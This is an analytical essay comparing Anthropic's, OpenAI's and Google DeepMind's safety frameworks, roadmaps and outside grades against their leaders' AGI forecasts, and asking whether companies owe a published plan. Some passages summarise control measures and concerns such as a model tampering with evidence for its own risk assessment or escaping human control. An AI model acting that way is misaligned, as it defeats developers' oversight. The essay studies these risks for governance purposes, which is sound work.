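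People also disagree about what counts as a plan. Rohin Shah, introduced in an 80,000 Hours interview as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the company's paper and almost never calls it a plan. He complains that people in AI safety have given the word a new meaning that makes it useless. For instance, he says, they expect a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure, which nobody outside the field expects. He doubts that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, contained a long discussion of what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. He would still call the claim that Google DeepMind has no plan misleading, though not uninformed.

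Shah is right that some critics ask for more than the word "plan" normally implies. Hobbhahn's ideal plan, for example, would state how much risk the company expects and how much it is prepared to take. But the fourth step of the argument requires only actions, dates and assumptions, which people in most trades would recognise as a plan. A builder's client, for instance, would expect to be told when the roof was due.

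The first five steps establish only a duty to plan, which a company could satisfy with an excellent document that only a few executives had read. The duty to publish depends entirely on the sixth step, which needs separate support. Critics often confuse the two duties, partly because outsiders can't tell whether a company has a secret plan or no plan.

### Three reasons to publish

The most practical reason to publish a plan is that outsiders can find mistakes in it. Hobbhahn wanted governments, academics and civil society to criticise the companies' plans and improve them. He thought publishing the safety frameworks had already helped in this way, even though some of the criticism was inaccurate or unhelpful.

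Hobbhahn's own post is a small test of the idea. He published a rough plan and got useful criticism. Readers noticed that the plan had no role for governments, that it overstated the danger of omitting a measure, and that its security level wouldn't stop the most capable states. He conceded one of these points outright. But he had invited corrections and had nothing to lose by agreeing with them.

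A company with a product to sell may be harder to persuade. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* is by an outside reviewer who read a draft of that document. The reviewer praised parts of the draft, but found that the public version often didn't fully address the criticisms, and so published blunter versions of them. The reviewer didn't expect Sam Altman to agree at once, but thought that open disagreement made the two more likely to converge over time. This is only one reviewer's account of one document, but it suggests that outside review can have little effect on a company, at least at first.

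Finding mistakes also doesn't clearly require showing the plan to the general public. Hobbhahn's second audience, experts bound by confidentiality agreements, would probably find most technical errors, and they could see the details that a public version leaves out. But publication adds critics whom nobody thought to invite, and it lets people see whether the company answered the criticism, which confidential reviewers can't tell them. It also lets officials prepare for what the plan assumes governments will do, such as protecting the company's data centres from foreign spies.

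Critics also argue that someone who announces that AGI is two years away but acts as if it were twenty years away is either insincere or reckless. The accusation has force, but it is only a reason to act on the forecast. A company that believed its forecast and prepared hard in private would be consistent without publishing a plan.

Consistency is a more direct reason to publish a plan when a company uses its forecast to influence others, as Anthropic did when it gave its forecast to the White House. If officials should reorganise their work around Anthropic's date, they can reasonably ask how the company is preparing for it. Unless the company tells them, they take on that work without knowing whether Anthropic has prepared for its own forecast.

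Hobbhahn's moral claim differs from both of these because it doesn't depend on publication doing any good. If a company exposes people to a serious risk, it owes them an explanation even if none of them can improve the plan. A surgeon, for example, has to explain an operation even to a patient who couldn't suggest a better technique. The comparison is imperfect because the public, unlike the patient, can't refuse. That seems to strengthen the case for an explanation, since it is the least people can ask for when nobody has asked their permission.

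The public may be entitled to less than a full plan, however. An ordinary reader needs to know what could go wrong, why the company thinks it can prevent that, and what it will do if it can't. Details such as the staffing of the monitoring team matter to expert reviewers and hardly anyone else. In some industries the public doesn't see such details, because a regulator examines them on its behalf. A company could argue that review by a regulator would fulfill its duty too. That argument would be stronger if such a regulator were in place, but a post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a "current paucity of frontier regulation".

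### What a leader's own forecast adds

If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, each company building it has a reason to prepare, whether the estimate comes from its chief executive or from someone outside the company. It is therefore fair to ask why the critics put so much emphasis on the leaders' forecasts.

Hobbhahn gave weight to the companies' statements as evidence because their staff learn about advances before the public does. He recognised that companies have some incentive to exaggerate, but noted that people who had left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, still argued for short timelines. A leader who had publicly forecast AGI for 2027 also couldn't plead ignorance after an accident that year, which would perhaps be a weak excuse even for an executive who had never considered the possibility.

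An AI company's leader also has some control over whether the forecast event happens, like someone who expects a river to flood and is also digging up its bank. Nobody would ask a meteorologist who only forecasts the flood for a plan to prevent it.

The duty should not depend entirely on the forecast, though. If only companies with short public forecasts had a duty to publish a plan, a company could escape it by telling its leaders to stop giving dates. Google DeepMind would owe less than Anthropic simply because its leaders speak more cautiously. The 2022 argument avoids this problem because it bases the duty on what a company is trying to build. The forecast then matters only because it shows when the company itself thinks the plan has to be ready.

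### When the forecast is uncertain

A company might reply that it can't reasonably publish a dated plan for an event whose date nobody knows. In the forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?*, a commentator guesses that Dario Amodei's view is roughly that a plan made in advance isn't very useful, because so much will depend on the situation at the time. Whether or not Amodei holds this view, it is a sensible one.

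Bensinger and Yudkowsky had largely answered this objection by allowing plans to branch. A company that doesn't know whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2032 can write down what it would do in each case and which observations would show which case it was in. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that even quick reactions to events aren't enough, because people have to know what they are aiming for before they can choose how to react.

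*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to uncertainty with a different recommendation, that people talk less about dates and choose measures that work under any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. A reader replied that the real mistake is planning around one median year and ignoring the rest of the distribution. Both arguments have merit. Safety frameworks already follow part of the post's advice, since their rules apply in any year, but someone still has to make sure the safeguards exist in time.

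Some simple arithmetic shows how much the uncertainty matters. Let p be the chance that the forecast is right. If it is right, publishing the plan lowers the chance of a catastrophe by r. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe and c the cost of publishing. Then publishing is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

If p is Hobbhahn's 10 per cent and publication would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so that r is 0.01, then p × r is 0.001. Publishing is then worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than a thousand times as bad as the downsides of publishing.

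If publishing costs $50 million in staff time and lost commercial advantage, and the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the expected benefit of publishing is $10 billion, or 200 times the cost. The $10 trillion figure is low for an event that might kill a large share of humanity. If the forecast has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected benefit is still $1 billion. Publishing stops being worthwhile only if that chance is below 1 in 2,000.

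So uncertainty about the date is a poor reason not to publish, and uncertainty about r is a much better one. If publication lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit at p = 0.1 drops to $10 million, which is less than the cost. If r is zero, because nobody useful reads the plan or the company ignores everyone who does, the expected benefit is zero whatever the values of p and L. If the published plan helps thieves or competitors more than it helps critics, r is negative, and the size of L becomes a strong reason for secrecy.

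Nobody has measured r, and the one percentage point is only an illustration. The limited evidence is mixed. Hobbhahn's readers improved his plan within a comment thread, but OpenAI's reviewer had less success. This evidence doesn't justify confidence that publication would prevent catastrophes, or that it would do nothing. The moral claim is useful here because it doesn't require a value for r.

The formula counts benefits only if the forecast is right, although a plan published for 2027 might still help if AGI arrived in 2031. It also applies more strongly to planning than to publishing. For planning, r measures the difference between having a plan and improvising, which is presumably much larger than the difference between a private plan and a public one. Uncertainty about dates therefore does little to weaken the first five steps of the argument.

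A company could also do this calculation honestly and still reach the wrong answer for the public, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose that publishing would cost the company $5 billion by giving away part of a technical lead, and that the company itself would lose $1 trillion in the catastrophe. With p and r as before, the company's expected benefit from publishing is $1 billion, so it doesn't publish. The world's expected benefit is $10 billion, twice the cost.

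Waiting for the uncertainty to shrink also has a drawback, because some safeguards take years to build. Hobbhahn suspected that much of the security a company would need when it automates its own research requires a few years of development and may not feel urgent beforehand, so it would exist in time only if the company had started early. If a safeguard takes three years, OpenAI had to begin by March 2025 to have it ready by March 2028, when the company hopes to have its automated AI researcher. Altman announced that target seven months after the starting date had passed. Anthropic had to begin by early 2024 to have the same safeguard ready by early 2027, the end of its forecast window, and Amodei didn't publish his first essay on powerful AI until October 2024.

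A company that waited to start on the slowest safeguards until its leaders were confident enough to forecast a year for AGI started too late. It can still decide which safeguards it will have to do without and what it will use in their place. The post on Anthropic's alignment blog does some of this. Its author expects that definitively solving the alignment problem could take many years and that developers can't count on waiting that long before they use early AGI systems. The author still thinks people can muddle through in a way that makes a good outcome likely, and proposes a strategy for doing so.

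Starting early can also waste effort. A company might spend three years perfecting a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and then switch to models that reason mostly in a form people can't read. Hobbhahn allowed for this possibility, which is why he wanted controls that don't depend on readable reasoning. But generally, the further away AGI is, the less anyone knows about what safeguards will need to prevent.

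A plan built only for early dates can also fail if AGI arrives later. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a plan is no good unless it can work in the time 2027 allows and has a fallback in case the crucial events come later. Hobbhahn's proposals are partly open to the criticism that they lack such a fallback. He gave low priority to fundamental research on how models work because he thought it was too risky with only two or three years left. That is reasonable advice for a company that will have AGI in 2027, but if AGI arrives in 2035, a company that followed it strictly will have neglected the research that most needed the extra eight years.

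## What the companies had published by mid-2026, and how outsiders graded it

By the end of June 2026, none of the three companies had published a safety plan that matched its leaders' AGI forecasts. Anthropic had come closest, with a public list of safety goals and a target date for each, but it had dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI still promised to halt development in the most dangerous cases, but gave no dates for the safeguards that would let it start again. Google DeepMind had described the technical work in detail but deliberately avoided tying it to a date.

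The documents do different jobs, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

- When does the company expect the dangerous capability?
- What has to be ready by then?
- Does the document cover AI that automates AI research?
- What happens if the safeguards are late?
- Does the document bind the company?

### Anthropic's policy of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025, two months after the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the policy gives no date for powerful AI. When a model reaches a capability threshold, Anthropic must raise its safeguards from ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), the standard that applied to all its models at the time, to ASL-3 or ASL-4.

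Two of the thresholds concern AI that does AI research. A model reaches the lower one when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic then has to meet the ASL-3 security standard and explain in writing how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model reaches the higher threshold when it speeds up progress to twice the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

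Anthropic measured this progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that the best models had gained 4.2-fold a year from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be a gain of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold.

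At the higher threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights. It had not yet defined ASL-4, and promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it would almost certainly pass the higher threshold, so by its own forecast Anthropic had a little over eighteen months to write the standard and meet it. The policy has no schedule for either. The only forecasts it requires are informal guesses, made at each round of thorough testing, about how much the model might improve before the next round.

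The policy was much stricter about late safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 protection and Anthropic could provide neither that nor an equally good temporary measure, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until that model's security was sufficient. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

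Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but said that it was becoming difficult to rule this out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a further precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### The rewrite of February 2026

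Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, no longer commits the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research.

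For each capability threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic will do on its own next to what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The two lists differ widely for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that no user or thief could cause a catastrophe with it, even with a leading state's help; that no malicious insider could; and that the model itself is unlikely to. The controls on insiders should restrict even the chief executive. Because the model might have done much of the research behind its own risk assessment, the developer should also consider whether the model has tampered with the evidence.

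Anthropic's own commitments at the same threshold are more modest. It will run experimental security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, systematically assess its models' alignment, and become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It will report on all of this and have at least one external party review the report. It says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

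The difference is clearest in security, where Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to protect against theft by states, while version 3.0 recommends that protection to everyone. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need the fourth level on RAND's security scale, which Hobbhahn had treated as the minimum for a single company.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until its own precautions were at least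 as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite.

The footnote in the 2025 policy shows that the older promise had limits too. The bigger change is in what Anthropic must do when it knows little about its competitors. The old policy required it to pause unless it could point to a rival passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas the new one lets it continue unless it has good evidence of its own lead or of its rivals' precautions. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, so the default will often apply. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't help anyone predict when it would.

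Outsiders disagreed about the change. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides itself whether the argument is good, which leaves almost nothing to constrain its decisions about releasing models.

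External review answers part of Mowshowitz's objection. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a report covers a model that can dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. The reviewer publishes an assessment of Anthropic's reasoning and redactions but can't block anything. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for doing so rests largely on competitors being just as dangerous.

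GovAI's defence of the rewrite is persuasive on honesty. A commitment that a company would abandon under pressure is worse than useless to a government that relies on it. But the old policy at least specified what would happen if the safeguards were late, which the new one does not do for the most likely kind of race.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. Anthropic writes that by early 2027 its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then. No other document from the three companies gives both a date for automated research and a list of what should be ready by that date.

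The table lists the goals and their later history, which comes from Anthropic's archive of superseded entries (*Previous goals*) and the October edition of the roadmap.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no further goal followed |
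| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met by 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly met, without the physical security part |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic |
| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
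| Find ways around safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate the investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Harden security throughout the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

Most of the dates fit the forecast well, but the security deadline does not. Anthropic plans to finish hardening its model weights and training against attackers by July 2027, up to six months after AI could, by its own forecast, be automating research. The roadmap doesn't include this goal among those to be finished by early 2027. Hobbhahn wanted the weights secure by the time a model could replace a top researcher, but on Anthropic's own dates, it might have such a model for months before it finished the security work.

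Another gap came to light in May 2026, when Anthropic reported on its study of whether it could run its research on isolated networks. Early discussions had left it sceptical that this would be feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It moved the relevant staff to the hardening work, which it thought would make it safer sooner, and extended the study by four and a half months. Adjusting the plan this way was sensible, and outsiders could see the change only because the original date was public. Anthropic didn't say whether hardened but connected systems would be enough protection against a determined state.

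Meeting some of the goals would also prove more than meeting others. The goal about bounty hunters had a clear test because Anthropic had to show that its own method found more substantial ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bounty programme had found together. Anthropic later reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The alignment goal had no such test. Anthropic committed to assessing its models regularly and publishing what it found, which it could have done even if it found that the models were badly misaligned. The goal doesn't specify which result would be good enough to let a model do research unsupervised, or what Anthropic would do if the result were worse.

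Anthropic states how confident it is of meeting several of its goals. It was "highly confident" of meeting the two due on 1 April, which involved writing a report and starting some projects, and had "moderate confidence" in the bounty-hunter goal and parts of the alignment goal. These statements are useful, but they only cover whether Anthropic will finish its tasks. The roadmap gives no estimate of how safe the company would be after finishing them, which is closer to what Hobbhahn wanted employees to know.

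Anthropic calls the goals public targets that it will grade itself against, and "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't meet it, and its risk reports must mention the goals it misses. The policy doesn't require the company to slow down if half the goals are unfinished in early 2027. The public version has redactions, but all full-time employees and the board can read the original.

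### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) comes closest to a forecast when it says that the company is "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one.

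OpenAI classes a model as High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It classes a model as Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. A model meets that standard if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024 and the pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to its o3 model in only four weeks.

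Under OpenAI's second test, a model is Critical once research speeds up about fivefold, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The companies use different baseline periods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company whose rate of progress had tripled would probably be past Anthropic's threshold and might be well short of OpenAI's, unless the superhuman agent had already appeared.

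Of the three companies, OpenAI says most clearly what it will do if safeguards aren't ready in time. If a model becomes Critical before OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, OpenAI will halt further development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

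This is in tension with the March 2028 target for an automated researcher, which OpenAI announced six months later. Such a researcher, working under human supervision, might not count as Critical, but it would probably be close. OpenAI had set a date for building it but not for deciding what safeguards a slightly more capable one would need. If OpenAI kept both promises, it could reach its target and then have to stop work while it designed those safeguards.

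The framework orders the safety work by capability. OpenAI writes that the safety research and security needed for a Critical model will require large investments, and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. It also says it will start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Starting then leaves enough time for a filter that takes a month to build, but probably far too little for safeguards that take years.

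OpenAI is more specific about what would make safeguards adequate. It lists several claims, any of which could be the start of a safety case that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm: the model can't carry out the harm alone, it reliably applies human values or follows instructions, people and other AI systems would catch it, or it has no access to the tools it would need. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

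OpenAI's promise also has a competitive exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit OpenAI, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) described the exception more broadly, reporting that the new version would let OpenAI release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that experts were divided over the changes.

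Two shorter OpenAI statements add little to the schedule. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) sets out principles such as using several layers of defence and preferring safety methods that improve as models do. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. It also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, and that doing so would take more technical work. Most of its recommendations were for governments and the wider industry. Within one year, OpenAI had published a forecast, a target and a rule about when to stop, but it had not published anything that connected the three.

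### Google DeepMind's measures for any date

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety calls AGI by 2030 plausible. Since there may be very little time, the company wants measures that it can apply quickly whenever they become necessary, an approach it calls "anytime". It therefore concentrates on measures that fit the way developers already train and run models, rather than on a completely new type of AI designed to be safe from the beginning. For example, a company can add a second model to an existing system to watch the first for suspicious behaviour.

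The paper describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The company first tries to train a model with the right aims. Since people will struggle to judge the work of a system with more knowledge than they have, the company would use AI to help them find the flaws, a method the paper calls amplified oversight. In case this training fails, the company also limits the model's access and monitors its behaviour, as it would with an employee it didn't trust.

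Both depend on capabilities growing fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort. If capabilities grow this way, Google DeepMind can test its measures on each generation of models and correct them before the next. The paper says AI might accelerate its own development, which would leave less time for each correction. By its own account, the paper covers technical measures against misuse and misalignment, says much less about accidents or harms that arise from many parties interacting, and is a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

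Being ready at any date would be a better answer to uncertainty than a plan for one year, but a company can't adopt a safety measure at short notice if the research behind it is unsolved. Monitoring, which already exists in some form, is much closer to being ready than amplified oversight of a system that outperforms nearly every expert. The paper doesn't separate the measures that would be ready in 2027 from those that need until 2030 or later, so in this respect Shah is right not to call it a plan.

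Google DeepMind sets out its rules for particular models in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The framework covers two levels of AI capability in this area: substantially accelerating AI development, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI. It recommends stronger security for the second level. A model that reaches either level can go on general release only after an internal body accepts the safety case. The framework gives no dates, and the company says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

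### The documents side by side

| Document | Timeline | What must be ready, and when | Automated AI research | If safeguards are late | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | None | Safeguards at each threshold; ASL-4 unspecified | Yes, two thresholds | Pause training, withdraw the model or delete it | Yes, with an exception for careless rivals |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap, 2026 | Automated research plausible from early 2027 | Most of a list of dated goals by then; hardened security by July 2027 | Yes, at a doubling of progress | Delay only in two competitive situations | Goals are not hard commitments |
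| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | None | Safeguards at each threshold; Critical ones unspecified | Yes, High and Critical | Halt development at Critical | Yes, with an exception for careless rivals |
| OpenAI's statements, March and November 2025 | Small discoveries in 2026, larger from 2028 | No schedule | Discussed in general terms | Nobody should deploy superintelligence without control | No |
| Google DeepMind's paper, 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 | Measures it can apply quickly; no schedule | Yes, as a reason time may be short | No rule | No |
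| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | None | Safeguards at each level | Yes, two levels | General release waits for approval | Adoption may depend on other companies |

"Binding" is too strong a word in every row, because each company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. The law makes these policies slightly more binding. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the fine is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic also says that it deals with such laws in separate documents, so missing a goal in the roadmap might not break any law.

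Regulators had considered asking companies for dates before the critics did in July 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to include best-effort estimates of risk timelines in their frameworks. Companies could give these as ranges or as probability distributions over several scenarios.

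In January 2025 Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a fuller plan than theirs, written for an imaginary developer called Magma. It lists the outcomes Magma should aim for, including a coordinated pause and a handover of safety research to trustworthy AI, and explains how Magma's priorities should change once AI noticeably accelerates research. Clymer had no trade secrets to protect and no staff to commit, so his task was easier than a real company's. But he set out the goals, turning points and fallbacks on his own, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't explain why the companies hadn't.

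### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade the companies. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes preparing for AI that could escape human control. The Independent reported that five of the eight companies received an F in December, leaving only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with passing grades.

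A further edition came out in July 2026, early enough that it mostly concerns the documents described here. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, drawing largely on public material and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Existential safety was again the weakest category. The three leading companies' grades were as follows:

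| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies all received an F for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, while the highest grade in 2025 was a D. This is weak evidence of improvement, since a D+ is only a third of a grade higher and the institute had changed the set of companies between editions. The difference between categories is more informative. Reviewers gave all three companies a B- or better for sharing information but a D or D+ for existential safety. So secrecy alone doesn't explain the low marks, since the reviewers had a good deal to read and still weren't persuaded that the companies were prepared.

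Only four of the 37 indicators concern existential safety, and a letter grade can't show whether a company lacks a schedule, a method or a fallback. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Outside experts award the grades, but the institute designs the index, and someone who thinks the danger is smaller would probably give existential safety less prominence.

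Stelling and colleagues' study, from December 2025, was narrower but more detailed. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supported each score with a quotation from the framework and a reason. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

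Part of the standard may be impossible to meet, which would excuse some of the low scores. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that an AI system will deceive its developers. But according to the study, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Companies could appoint a senior risk officer without any scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

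Several of the study's findings bear on the complaint about plans. The study found that measures against losing control of AI were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies mostly described research directions instead of the safeguards the criteria called for. Companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall at every company. The table above shows the same pattern in the three leading companies, including in documents newer than the study.

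The study predates Anthropic's version 3.0, so the 34 per cent score does not apply to the current policy. The dated goals and external reviews might raise the score, and the weaker promise to pause might lower it, so the overall change is hard to guess.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may do more or less than it has written down, which limits both the index and their study. They also scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could gain marks for a safeguard that wouldn't work. The institute's survey goes somewhat beyond public texts. Cumming (2025) says in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time. But the companies report on themselves, and nobody goes inside them to check their answers.

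Google DeepMind made much the same point in July 2025, when a spokesperson told the Guardian that the company's safety work went well beyond what outside reports had captured. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the critics' request for publication, and outsiders can't give credit for work the company doesn't describe.

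## Whether the forecasts are promotional

The critics who demand a plan that fits the leaders' dates assume that the leaders believe those dates. Many people doubt this. They think the forecasts are promotional, and that company leaders predict AGI within a few years because doing so helps them raise money, attract staff and influence regulation.

### What a short forecast can earn

In *AI Could Be Dangerous* (September 2026), the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger argued that Sam Altman's grim predictions about work are a message to investors that they must put their money in now or miss the boom. That message depends on a near date, because an investor who expects AGI in 2045 can wait. Investors paid a record $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares when the company first sold them to the public in November, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic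 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Other sceptics suspect a regulatory motive. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic wants the federal government to halt its competitors' progress before Meta's open models catch up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Both sources are partisan, but others share the suspicion. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery" and asked why companies racing to build AI would suddenly want the government to regulate them. A short forecast would help a company that wanted to write its own rules, since officials who expect AGI within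 two years have little time to find other advisers.

There is less direct evidence about recruitment. The State of AI, a news site, describes Anthropic as deliberately hiring people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Such people would have more reason to join at once if they thought AGI was two years away.

An opinion article in ITWeb argues that when companies present AI as unstoppable, questions about evidence and cost begin to sound like resistance to progress. It also complains that the industry first asked for money because AI would bring abundance, and now cites the dangers as a reason to ask for more. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a similar argument about blame, saying that the more people discuss what a future AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now.

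### Timing and shifting definitions

The most common evidence that the forecasts are promotional is that bold statements tend to appear near share offerings. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft share-offering document. Three days later it published its warning about recursive self-improvement, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. A writer in the Miami Herald concluded that the company's safety message and its growth efforts "run on the same calendar". Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that, a few days later, Altman published a long account of his vision for AI alongside OpenAI's announcement about going public.

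These coincidences are weaker evidence than they look, because AI companies raise money so often. Suppose a company has three big financial events a year, evenly spaced, and any statement within a month of one counts as suspicious. The suspicious periods then cover six months of the year, so about half of the company's statements would count as suspicious even if it chose their dates at random. In addition, Amodei's earliest short forecast, from October 2024, came about two years before the share offering.

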